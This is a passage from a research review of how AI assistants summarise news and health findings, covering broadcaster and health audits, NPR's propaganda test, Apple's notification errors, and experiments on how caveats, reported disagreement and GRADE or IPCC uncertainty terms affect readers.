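The BBC's own graders found fewer problems than they had six months earlier. Significant problems of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, missing context from 22% to 13%, and opinion presented as fact from 12% to 3%. Some of this may be due to easier questions, since the second audit had to fix its questions further in advance and so included fewer fast-moving stories. But the first audit used paid versions of three of the assistants, so the improvement may be larger than it looks.

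### Missing context, opinion as fact and a confident tone

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the faults the broadcasters found into types, and one of its examples concerns climate science. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. Both of ChatGPT's numbers came from the source, but its answer gave almost the opposite impression. An accurate summary fits in 14 words: "Climate change intensified 25 of the 29 weather disasters from 2024 that researchers investigated."

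Copilot and ChatGPT both made errors in explaining how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs. Copilot gave the White House's explanation as fact and left out that several economists had refuted it. ChatGPT adopted the criticism, calling the methods "simplistic, even flawed", and attributed those words to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had not used them. To avoid both errors, the toolkit recommends saying whose view is being given.

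Naming the speaker doesn't show how much support a view has. The EBU toolkit lists it as a fault to ignore the "relative strength or weight of opposing opinions" or to imply a false balance or consensus, but its examples under that heading are simpler. In one, Copilot used an article about a radio debate on Chinese exports and reported only one of the two sides.

The rule against editorialisation can also discourage a fair account of the evidence. A journalist at the German broadcaster ARD objected when Gemini wrote that slowing climate change requires a rapid cut in emissions to zero. The objection was reasonable in that Gemini credited the claim to ARD without linking to an article. But climate scientists broadly agree that warming will continue until net carbon dioxide emissions fall to about zero, so part of what the journalist marked as opinion is close to a summary of the science. A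 developer who trained a model to avoid such objections might also teach it not to say where the weight of evidence lies.

Assistants sometimes credited expert opinion to the wrong source. Gemini wrote of an "expert consensus from the BBC News and other health authorities" that the risk from bird flu was very low, although the BBC only reports what experts think. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of the Los Angeles fires by Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London.

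The toolkit also lists an overconfident tone as a fault, but the journalists did not score it separately, so there is no figure for how often it occurred. In one of the toolkit's examples, ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, in its own voice, that the situation of the French politician Marine Le Pen was "a turning point in French politics". An example closer to science, which the main audit report lists under missing context, concerns a forecast of deaths after the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar. The US Geological Survey's model had given a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini said the agency had estimated that the toll "could exceed 10,000", which kept a hedge but omitted the probability. The assistants also refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, another sign of overconfidence. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation where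 a good reporter would have written "we don't know".

### Health answers

A health audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues is the clearest attempt to grade false balance. In February 2025 they asked five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek) 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated the answers, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional advice. Half the answers were problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly.

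BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*, the April 2026 press release on the study, reports that the scoring covered accuracy and completeness, with particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. It gives no separate figure for false balance, so the overall result doesn't show how common that fault was.

Open questions, which usually called for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The rest came from closed questions, which often had one correct answer that matched the scientific consensus. One possible reason for the difference is that a list can present a discredited treatment as equal to a proven one unless the writer comments on each item.

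The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. They answered confidently throughout, with few caveats. According to the release, 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. That would leave only 20 such answers for the other four chatbots combined, which is hard to reconcile with the release's statement that quality did not differ significantly between the chatbots. The 29 probably includes the somewhat problematic answers.

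Tiller and colleagues worded their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the error rate. ScienceAlert makes the same point but argues that the test was still realistic, because most people use the free versions and few people word health questions carefully.

Newer models did better on a much narrower subject. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist. It found an inaccurate or misleading statement in 8 of 44 answers, four from Copilot and four from Gemini, and no advice it classed as potentially harmful. A study of one injury is too narrow to show that chatbots have improved on health in general.

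Some AI health answers go wrong by leaving out caveats. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a medical journal editorial, describes a study in which chatbots left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage and suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history. The editorial also reports failings in AI summaries in search results.

### AI summaries above search results

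People who search the web may see an AI summary without asking for one, and in at least one test these summaries did worse than chatbots. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, three of which regularly produced AI summaries.

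NPR compared the answers with NewsGuard's fact checks. An answer succeeded if it opened by correcting the false story, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Chatbots succeeded about three-quarters of the time. The search summaries succeeded less often, though still in most cases, and they failed to challenge the false story more often than a first page of ordinary links did. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, rejected most of the false stories. Bing's summaries failed to reject most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

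Search summaries are usually shorter than chatbot answers, so brevity may be part of the reason, but the products also use different models and sources. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on few answers.

The test is most useful because it took into account where a caveat appears. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI credited the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Meta AI did not say until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a success. A summary that kept only the opening of the answer would have repeated the false claim without the caveat.

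Google disagreed with the method, saying that many of the "failed" answers offered useful context and links and that the questions were rare. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said it encourages people to check sources, and the failed questions NPR had shared with it no longer produce a summary. State-aligned sources appeared more often in the failed answers from Anthropic's Claude than in its successful ones. Anthropic replied that it designs Claude "to note when claims are disputed". OpenAI pointed to its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, which favours "positions with the strongest scientific support".

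Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis checked Google's AI Overviews claim by claim and found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims, NPR reports. A small fraction of these cases involved fabrication, and the rest lacked citations. Google responded that an overview sometimes draws on several pages and can combine results from several related searches.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had published corrections. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. A striking new scientific result may present a similar problem, with dozens of news stories about the claim and perhaps one technical paper that challenges it.

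### Apple's news notifications

Only the Apple case involves summaries as short as a notification. In December 2024 some iPhones showed a false alert, apparently from the BBC, that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple that month. Apple replied in January, promising an update to make clear when AI had written a summary. Critics said a label was not enough, and there were also reports of errors in summaries of Sky News, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Apple then suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* describes.

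Publishers had reason to worry about being named as the source of such errors. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

Apple restored notification summaries for news apps in a test version of its software in July 2025 and said it had improved them. The summaries now appear in italics with a label that names Apple's AI, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* soon reported more strange summaries from the test version. A month after the full release, 9to5Mac wrote that the feature seemed to be performing better than before. These are impressions and individual complaints, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

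### How far the results apply to disputed science

Few of the questions in these audits concern a live scientific dispute. The EBU named the six shared questions whose answers most often had significant problems other than sourcing, and the six whose answers had them least often. Only one of the 12, "Is climate change getting better?", called for a summary of scientific evidence. Such problems appeared in 38% of answers to it, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. Questions that need interpretation seem to be harder, but one climate question is limited evidence.

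The NPR test used only stories known to be false, and the health audit concentrated on questions that the evidence clearly answers. An assistant that always sided with the established view would do well on both, even though it would wrongly dismiss a reanalysis that exposed a real flaw in a published trial. The audits can therefore show when an assistant gives too much credit to a weak challenge, but not when it gives too little to a strong one.

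Developers have also replaced many of the systems tested. The EBU tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the free version of ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5 by the time the EBU published its results in October 2025. The researchers behind the health audit published it 14 months after collecting the answers.

The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a current assistant would summarise a disputed finding in 20 words. The examples are more useful, because they come from products people were using and include errors that a simple check of names and numbers would miss, such as the one about the 29 weather disasters.

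## How do readers respond to caveats and reported disagreement?

In most experiments, a caveat makes a finding sound less certain to readers without making the story less interesting or its source much less trustworthy. Reporting disagreement is riskier because it often leads readers to think experts are more divided than they are. Adding a sentence about where most experts stand can partly correct that impression. Almost all of this evidence comes from news articles and short passages, not one-line summaries.

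### What press officers and journalists do with caveats

Press officers and journalists also overstate science when they condense it. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 and the 668 news stories that followed. Texts counted as exaggerated if they went further than the journal article, for example by giving more direct advice or by presenting a correlation as a cause. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) did the same for 534 press releases from eight journals, including *Nature* and the *Lancet*.

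The table gives percentages. The last two columns show how often news stories exaggerated, depending on whether the press release had done so.

| Press releases from | Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News, if the release exaggerated | News, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Advice | 40 | 58 | 17 |
| Universities | Causal claims | 33 | 81 | 18 |
| Universities | Claims about people from non-human research | 36 | 86 | 10 |
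| Journals | Advice | 23 | 46 | 25 |
| Journals | Causal claims | 21 | 80 | 26 |

Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the press releases, and it seems to have gained the universities very little extra coverage. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Caveats also carry over from press releases to the news. Only about one release in seven had a caveat about cause and effect. Of the stories based on those releases, 46% included a caveat too, compared with 10% of stories based on other releases. Sumner and colleagues found no sign that caveats put journalists off, since 63% of releases with a causal caveat made the news, compared with 47% of those without.

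An assistant summarising a press release is in much the same position as these journalists. Some press offices have become more careful. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports a fall in overstated causal claims after the first of these studies came out. News outlets may be less consistent. Fiscutean and Rosu found that general news outlets used more words expressing scientific uncertainty early in the COVID-19 pandemic, then returned to their old level once it was over.

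### What does a caveat cost?

The press-release studies are correlational, and releases with caveats may have attracted journalists for some other reason. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, therefore ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For some releases they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" instead of "increases" for a correlational study. For others they suggested an explicit caveat about cause and effect, both changes, or only a synonym that didn't change the meaning. The press officers could refuse these suggestions.

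Releases made the news 55% of the time, whether or not the researchers had tried to align the wording with the evidence. The share was 53% with a suggested caveat and 56% without one, a difference that was not significant. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because many press officers were already writing cautiously on their own. In the final releases about observational studies, 82% of main claims were cautious without the researchers' help and 91% with it, so journalists had little difference to react to.

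Adams and colleagues also compared the releases by their final wording, regardless of their randomly assigned groups. When the release had a caveat, 20% of news stories included one, compared with under 1% when it did not. Releases with a caveat again got more coverage (66% against 52%), but this comparison has the same weakness as the earlier studies.

Readers don't seem to find caveats boring. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019), 83 people read nine short science stories and rated how confident the researchers seemed, from 0 to 100. Some stories ended with a general caveat, that the scientists wanted more research before generalising, and others added a specific reason. The general caveat lowered the rating by about 14 points and the specific one by about 19. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages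 divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.90 for the general caveat and 1.18 for the specific one, and 0.8 is usually called large. Another 81 people rated how interesting the stories were, and the caveats made no difference. A third group didn't find the stories with caveats harder to understand.

Caveats didn't put off journalism students either. In a mock newsroom, 29 students judged which press releases deserved a story, and neither a caveat nor a hedge in the headline changed their choices. Only 17 of the 323 reasons they gave for their decisions on releases with caveats were about the caveat.

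A less comforting experiment used caveats that did not actually limit the findings. One story reported that testosterone reduced empathy, and ended with a remark that the hormone also increased activity in a part of the brain involved in recognising faces. When the remark began "One caveat to the findings", readers rated the researchers about 6 points less confident. It had no such effect when it began "In an exciting development".

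Bott and colleagues conclude that writers should include a caveat even if most readers will not understand it. But the result also suggests that readers respond partly to the presence of a caveat, whatever its content. A reader who sees that "a reanalysis including dropouts found no difference" may trust the somnarel trial less without knowing why dropouts matter, and a worthless objection might also lower her trust. Readers do respond to the content as well, since the specific caveats had the largest effect and the nonsense ones the smallest.

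These effects are probably larger than they would be in ordinary reading. The caveat was the last thing people read before they answered, and in a later experiment with complete press releases the effect fell to d = 0.36. The question was also about the researchers' confidence, so the answers don't show how much readers themselves believed the finding.

Caveats may discourage readers more when they are deciding what to share. Across more than two million Twitter posts about scientific findings, users shared posts less often when they expressed more uncertainty. An experiment with messages written by a language model had the same result. These posts are much closer in length to a notification than Bott's stories are. The two results are compatible, because a reader can find a cautious message interesting and still not share it. But a company that judged its summaries by how often people shared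 them would have a reason to remove the caveats.

### Do caveats reduce trust?

Readers' responses depend on the kind of uncertainty a caveat expresses. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) sorted 68 experiments with 38,947 participants by the kind of uncertainty mentioned in the text: a gap in knowledge, a numerical range or probability, the general fact that science can change, or disagreement among experts or studies. Disagreement accounted for most of the negative effects and never had a positive one. Numerical ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or none. Results were mixed for knowledge gaps and for statements that science can change.

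"Negative" in this review means that readers believed the message less, found it less credible or were less willing to follow its advice. Those effects are a problem for a public health campaign, but a caveat in a summary of a shaky finding is meant to make readers believe the finding somewhat less. It would be more worrying if readers lost trust in whoever disclosed the uncertainty.

The best-known evidence that caveats increase trust comes from Jakob Jensen. His dissertation, *Simplifying Science* (2007), describes how news coverage strips caveats from cancer research. In the version he published a year later, 601 students found both scientists and journalists more trustworthy when an article stated the limits of the research, and they found the scientists no less expert. Trust rose when the scientists behind the study described its limits themselves, but not when an outside scientist did.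 When researchers repeated the test on shoppers, journalists gained credibility but scientists did not. Caveats may have other benefits too. In *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues found that 1,082 participants were less fatalistic about cancer after reading stories with caveats.

An experiment on COVID-19 vaccines had the opposite result. In April 2021, as vaccines were becoming widely available in the United States, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024) gave American adults a news article with or without hedges. Those who read the hedged version were less favourable towards the vaccine, less willing to have it, and less trusting of both the scientists and the reporting. The size of these effects depended on what people believed about knowledge and how much they wanted to hear about uncertainty. But in a later experiment on booster doses,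 with 837 students and 431 members of the public, Wicke (2025), in *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage*, found that hedges had no direct effect on trust or on attitudes to the booster. Telling readers that the research was a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed, also made no difference. The timing may explain the conflict, because people deciding whether to have a brand-new vaccine had more reason to react to hedges.

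Readers seem to lose less trust in a number when its uncertainty is given as a numerical range than when it is described in words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. A typical text gave the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some participants also saw a range, and others were told that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the four experiments, the range slightly lowered trust in the number (d = −0.15) and left trust in its source unchanged. The verbal caveat lowered trust in the number much more (d = −0.55) and trust in the source a little (d = −0.21).

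In a fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a live article on the BBC News website answered questions about an unemployment rate. Adding a range made the figure seem a little less certain, but did not change trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly the same pattern with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but not in the source.

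Most of these texts reported official statistics that nobody was challenging. A range such as "between 5 and 29 minutes sooner" would show readers how precise the somnarel trial was, but not that there is a dispute over its dropouts.

All these effects look small in a newer meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), which pooled the numerical results of 71 studies with 62,895 participants. The table shows the pooled values of d. Asterisks mark the statistically significant values, several of which only just reached significance.

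| What the text mentioned | How uncertain the finding seemed | Credibility | Attitudes | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.41* | −0.08 | −0.12* | −0.12 |
| Gaps in knowledge | 0.29* | 0.09* | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Numerical ranges or measurement limits | 0.13* | −0.06 | −0.15* | 0.04 |

Gustafson and Rice's review found no case in which numerical ranges did harm, while the review by Guo and colleagues found slightly worse attitudes, though from only three studies. Uncertainty also slightly lowered credibility for health topics, but not for technology or the environment. One difficulty is that researchers rarely measure the same thing. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) counted 68 different measures of uncertainty in 58 studies. On present evidence, fear of losing readers' trust is a poor reason to leave out a caveat, except possibly in urgent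 health decisions.

### What does reported disagreement do?

Disagreement has the largest effect in the table (0.41) on how uncertain a finding seems. That is helpful when experts are divided and harmful when they are not.

Dixon and Clarke (2013) tested false balance on the claim that vaccines cause autism, which scientists have thoroughly refuted. Among their 320 students, those who read an article that gave both sides similar weight became less certain that vaccines were safe, thought scientists were more divided, and were less inclined to vaccinate. Gustafson and Rice list several later experiments on vaccines and climate change in which reported disagreement also made scientists seem less certain.

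Telling readers how many experts are on each side may not stop them from overestimating disagreement. In an experiment, Koehler (2016) told people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims, and some of them also read a comment from one economist on each side. The comments made lopsided questions look more evenly divided, even though readers had the exact count. Readers apparently give a single quoted opponent more weight than one vote in a tally. The same thing could happen with a 20-word summary that gives half its space to the objection.

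The effects of reporting disagreement vary by topic. In *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) found that, in a national sample of 2,247 Americans, reported disagreement had some negative effects for climate change but none for genetically modified food labelling or machinery hazards. Readers' existing opinions can also matter. In one vaccine experiment, disagreement made supporters more supportive and opponents more opposed. By contrast, van der Bles and colleagues found that people's views on immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures. Reported disagreement may let people side with whichever expert they already liked.

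### Can a weight-of-evidence statement repair the damage?

A weight-of-evidence statement tells the reader how expert opinion or evidence is divided, for example "most sleep researchers doubt the result". Kohl and colleagues (2016) added such a statement to a news story with two conflicting claims, one of them much better supported. In their study of 352 students, those who read the statement saw less uncertainty in the science than those who read only the two claims, although the statement removed only some of that uncertainty. In another experiment, with 197 students, an article on vaccines and autism combined a hedge with a statement of the true weight of evidence. Gustafson and Rice report that readers of this version thought scientists were more certain and less divided. Imundo and Rapp (2022) found that false balance about climate change lowered people's estimates of how much experts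 agree, and that a weight-of-evidence statement reduced this effect.

These results are consistent, but most of them concern questions on which nearly every expert agrees. They provide little evidence about a dispute such as somnarel's, where one analysis is probably better than the other and few experts have expressed a view. The samples were also small, and two of the three experiments relied on students.

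Telling readers that experts agree can also backfire. In two experiments with 3,331 people, researchers varied the share of experts who supported an environmental policy, using figures such as 60%, 80% and 98%. Greater agreement increased support for the policy among people who already trusted scientists but reduced it among those who did not, perhaps because they saw near-unanimity as a sign of collusion. This result concerns support for the policy, and distrustful readers might still have learned correctly that the experts agree.

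Warning people in advance that someone may try to exaggerate a scientific dispute has also helped. Gustafson and Rice note that in two experiments on climate change, such warnings could eliminate the effect of misleading claims about disagreement. A notification is too short to include one.

### From articles to a single sentence

Headlines are the closest thing to a one-line summary that researchers have tested on people. Ecker and colleagues (2014) gave people complete articles under headlines that were either fair or subtly misleading. One article reported that burglaries had risen slightly in the past year but fallen substantially over ten years, and the misleading headline mentioned only the rise. Misleading headlines impaired readers' memory of factual articles and skewed the conclusions they drew from opinion pieces, even though the articles contained the correct information, which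 people who read only a summary don't see.

Small changes of wording can convey caution even in a headline, but readers do not notice every distinction that scientists intend. In their trial, Adams and colleagues relied on earlier research into how people understand headlines. They treated both "increases" and "can increase" as strong claims, and both "may increase" and "is linked to" as cautious ones. Changing "increases" to "can increase" as a hedge may therefore not make a summary sound more cautious to readers. Changing "is linked to" to "may increase" turns a correlation into a possible cause, and many readers will not notice that difference either.

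A one-word hedge may do little to warn readers that a claim is uncertain. When van der Bles and colleagues put "estimated" or "around" before a number, readers judged it no more uncertain than the number alone. Hedges such as "might" did have an effect in Peters and colleagues' experiment on generic statements, but it was modest.

The length of a text seems to make little difference to how readers respond to mentions of uncertainty. The texts in the meta-analysis ranged from 23 to 1,227 words, with a median of 123, and Guo and colleagues found that mentions of uncertainty had slightly stronger effects in shorter ones. If that trend continued down to 20 words, cutting a text from 123 words to 20 would make a finding seem more uncertain by only about 0.03 on the scale of d and worsen attitudes by about 0.04. Readers may therefore react similarly to a notification, but this inference is tentative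 because longer and shorter texts also differed in topic and design, and very few can have been as short as a notification.

A bigger difference may be who voices the doubt. Jensen's scientists gained trust by admitting the limits of their own work, but disagreement comes from other people, and an AI summary adds a third party whom readers may trust more or less than either. Someone who reads "a reanalysis found no difference" might lose trust in the original researchers, the critics or the assistant, and experiments with newspaper articles are little help in predicting which.

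## Which caveats should survive the cut?

A caveat should stay in a short summary if deleting it would change what a reasonable reader believes about the finding or does because of it. By this test, "in mice" nearly always stays and "more research is needed" nearly always goes. Most caveats that pass add only one to three words when the writer builds them into the claim, so even a notification can include a few.

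### The deletion test

A caveat should survive if readers who see it would believe different things or make different choices from readers who don't. This depends on what people assume when it is left out. A summary of a prostate cancer trial doesn't need to say "in men", but most people who read that a compound shrinks tumours will assume that it did so in humans.

The evidence must also justify the change in belief. The irrelevant caveat in the testosterone story lowered readers' confidence, but it should still go.

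*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that compared summaries with and without caveats about certainty. In it, 995 adults in Norway and the United States read a summary of a real trial of whether wearing glasses helps to prevent COVID-19. Some versions described how certain the evidence was, and some also gave a margin of error. In Norway, 23% of those who saw neither said they would probably wear glasses, or recommend them, during a surge in cases. Three of the four versions with a certainty caveat cut that share by 14 to 19 percentage points. In the United States, the share was 36% among those who saw neither, and it fell, by about 21 points, only when the summary gave both.

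When cases were few, the caveats had no detectable effect on what people planned to do, so the effect of a caveat can depend on the decision. Holst and colleagues also cite two earlier trials in which readers tended to assume that evidence was good unless they were told otherwise. If that is generally true, a summary that omits how certain the evidence is will usually leave readers too confident.

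### Applying the test to common caveats

Whether a study shows cause or only correlation almost always matters. "Coffee prevents dementia" gives people a reason to drink more coffee, while "coffee drinkers had less dementia" leaves open the possibility that healthier people drink more of it. The species matters too, because most treatments that work in mice never reach patients. Which people were studied matters when others might apply the result to themselves, as a healthy thirty-year-old might with somnarel.

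A summary can mislead when it gives the size of an effect only in relative terms. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a treatment that cuts hip fractures by 16%. Among 1,000 older people, the treatment prevents about 3 fractures a year if 20 would otherwise break a hip, and 32 if 200 would. Without the starting risk, a reader learns very little from "16% fewer hip fractures" about what she stands to gain. When there is no room for the absolute number, the word "slightly" is more informative than the percentage.

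The length of a trial matters when people would use a treatment for longer than the researchers studied it. Lasting only twelve weeks is a serious limitation in a trial of a weight-loss drug that patients may take for years, but trial length hardly matters for a local anaesthetic.

Preprint status, reliance on a single study and company funding are mainly reasons to be less certain, so one hedge can often cover all three. Santesso and colleagues describe a similar choice in developing their standard wording. An early version used different phrases for different weaknesses in the evidence, but the developers later dropped the distinction because readers need to know the overall level of certainty. Funding deserves its own mention when critics object to the sponsor's role, or when the reader is deciding whether to buy the sponsor's product.

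A summary should mention a dispute when credible researchers challenge the main claim, because a reader who doesn't know about the challenge will accept a result that part of the field rejects. It can usually leave out objections from a tiny fringe, because they wouldn't change the mind of a reasonable reader who knew how little support they had.

### An order of priority

When more caveats pass the deletion test than will fit, the writer has to rank them. The following order is a proposal based on that test. It is not established practice, and no experiment has compared it with the alternatives.

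1. Species, population, and whether the study shows cause or only correlation. Without these, the summary may make a claim that the study never tested.
2. Certainty, including the existence of a serious dispute.
3. The size of the effect in absolute terms.
4. Duration.
5. The particular reasons for doubt, such as a single study, a preprint or the source of funding.

Certainty ranks above size because there is little point in describing an effect's size precisely if the effect may not exist. The low ranking of reasons for doubt is easier to dispute. Readers can't tell from "may" what is wrong with the evidence, and in the experiments on news stories, a specific caveat lowered confidence more than a general one. If there is room, adding a reason is therefore better than adding a second hedge. For example, "may reduce pain, in one small trial" is more informative than "may possibly reduce pain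 somewhat".

The order also depends on what the summary is for. A patient choosing a treatment needs to know whether the trial included people like her and, almost as much, how large the absolute effect was. A serious side effect may matter more than either. Someone curious about a new dinosaur has no decision to make, so the most important caveat is whether other palaeontologists accept the claim. For a shopper comparing supplements, a note that the manufacturer paid for the only study may belong near the top.

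An assistant often can't tell which of these readers it is writing for. A notification about a drug will reach some people who take it, so health findings should probably follow the patient's order by default.

### Caveats inside the claim

The table shows how many words some common caveats add to an invented headline.

| Caveat | Without it | With it | Extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A past result, not a general rule | Drug reduces pain | Drug reduced pain | 0 |
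| Preprint | Study finds drug reduces pain | Preprint finds drug reduces pain | 0 |
| Certainty | Drug reduces pain | Drug may reduce pain | 1 |
| Small effect | Drug reduces pain | Drug slightly reduces pain | 1 |
| Funding | Trial finds drug reduces pain | Company-funded trial finds drug reduces pain | 1 |
| Species | Drug reduces pain | Drug reduces pain in mice | 2 |
| Correlation | Coffee prevents dementia | Coffee was linked to less dementia | 3 |
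| Duration | Drug reduces pain | Drug reduces pain over 12 weeks | 3 |

Short caveats are not always effective. Many readers may not know what a preprint is, and the label made no difference in the booster-dose experiment. The past tense is more effective than one might expect. In the experiment on generic statements, it narrowed readers' interpretation slightly more than a hedge did.

"More research is needed to confirm these findings" takes eight words and would be equally true of a mouse study and a trial of 20,000 people. A general warning does make readers more cautious, but if an assistant adds one to every summary, readers can't use it to tell strong findings from weak ones.

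A caveat may also have less effect if it comes last. *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, a randomised trial, put its statements about uncertainty after the results. The paper suggests that this may have weakened them, and that health information could start with the quality of the evidence instead. Position is only a possible explanation, because caveats at the end of news stories had large effects in the experiments by Bott and colleagues. Still, the end of a message is the part most likely to be cut off on a small screen.

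### GRADE's standard phrases

Two fields already have short, standard phrases for expressing certainty. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a method for rating medical evidence, mostly in systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. Reviewers rate the certainty of each result as high, moderate, low or very low. They consider the risk of bias, disagreement between studies, how directly the studies address the question, how precise the estimate is, and whether unfavourable results may have gone unpublished. They then choose a phrase that conveys both the certainty and the size of the effect.

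| Certainty | Large effect | Moderate effect | Small but important effect | Trivial or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | results in a large reduction | reduces | reduces slightly | results in little to no difference |
| Moderate | probably results in a large reduction | probably reduces | probably reduces slightly | probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | may result in a large reduction | may reduce | may reduce slightly | may result in little to no difference |

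When certainty is very low, the main option is to say "the evidence is very uncertain", and the summary can leave out the direction of the effect. Reviewers still use these phrases, and *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a recent overview of systematic reviews, sets out the same four levels.

Santesso and colleagues chose the wording after workshops and a survey of 110 people, mostly specialists in review or guideline methods. About half the respondents rejected statements that used several qualifiers to describe a small effect, and some said that so many could be confusing. Others worried that "may" could mean "may or may not". The survey doesn't show whether the public understands the phrases that specialists accept.

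Holst and colleagues asked people who had read a summary how sure we can be that glasses help to prevent COVID-19. The intended answer was "mixed but more unsure than sure". When the summary left out the margin of error, 21% of Americans chose that answer with no certainty caveat, 33% with GRADE's wording and 37% with plainer language. In Norway the figures were 42%, 42% and 53%. In the pooled results, plain language helped, but the benefit of GRADE's wording was uncertain. There were four possible answers, so some of the "wrong" ones were only slightly off.

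"Probably" and "may" are useful short hedges, but an assistant cannot assume that readers know the GRADE scale behind them. It should take the level of certainty from a published review where there is one. If it writes "probably reduces" after reading a single abstract, the phrase sounds like a GRADE rating but isn't based on a GRADE assessment.

### The IPCC's calibrated terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has one scale for confidence and another for likelihood, which is expressed as a probability. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines confidence as a judgement about how good the evidence is and how far the evidence and the experts agree. Its five levels, from "very low" to "very high", do not stand for probabilities.

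| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The guidance also supports leaving some caveats out. Authors may state a finding as plain fact if the evidence is overwhelming. They should present findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and carefully explain why they include them.

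Readers often misunderstand the IPCC's likelihood terms. In an international study described by Fordham University, people read a sentence that called more frequent heat waves and heavy rain "very likely". The IPCC means at least 90%, but most people took it to mean around 70%. Putting numbers beside the words helped, and doubled the share of readers who understood the most extreme terms as intended. The psychologist Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC print the range each time and let authors narrow it, as in "Likely (65%–75%)".

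A summary that uses "unlikely" can also suggest a dispute where none exists. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, participants took "unlikely" and "a small probability" to mean about the same chance, between 15% and 19% on average. Yet 53% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 26% for "a small probability". In another experiment, people perceived more agreement from a numerical range than from "unlikely".

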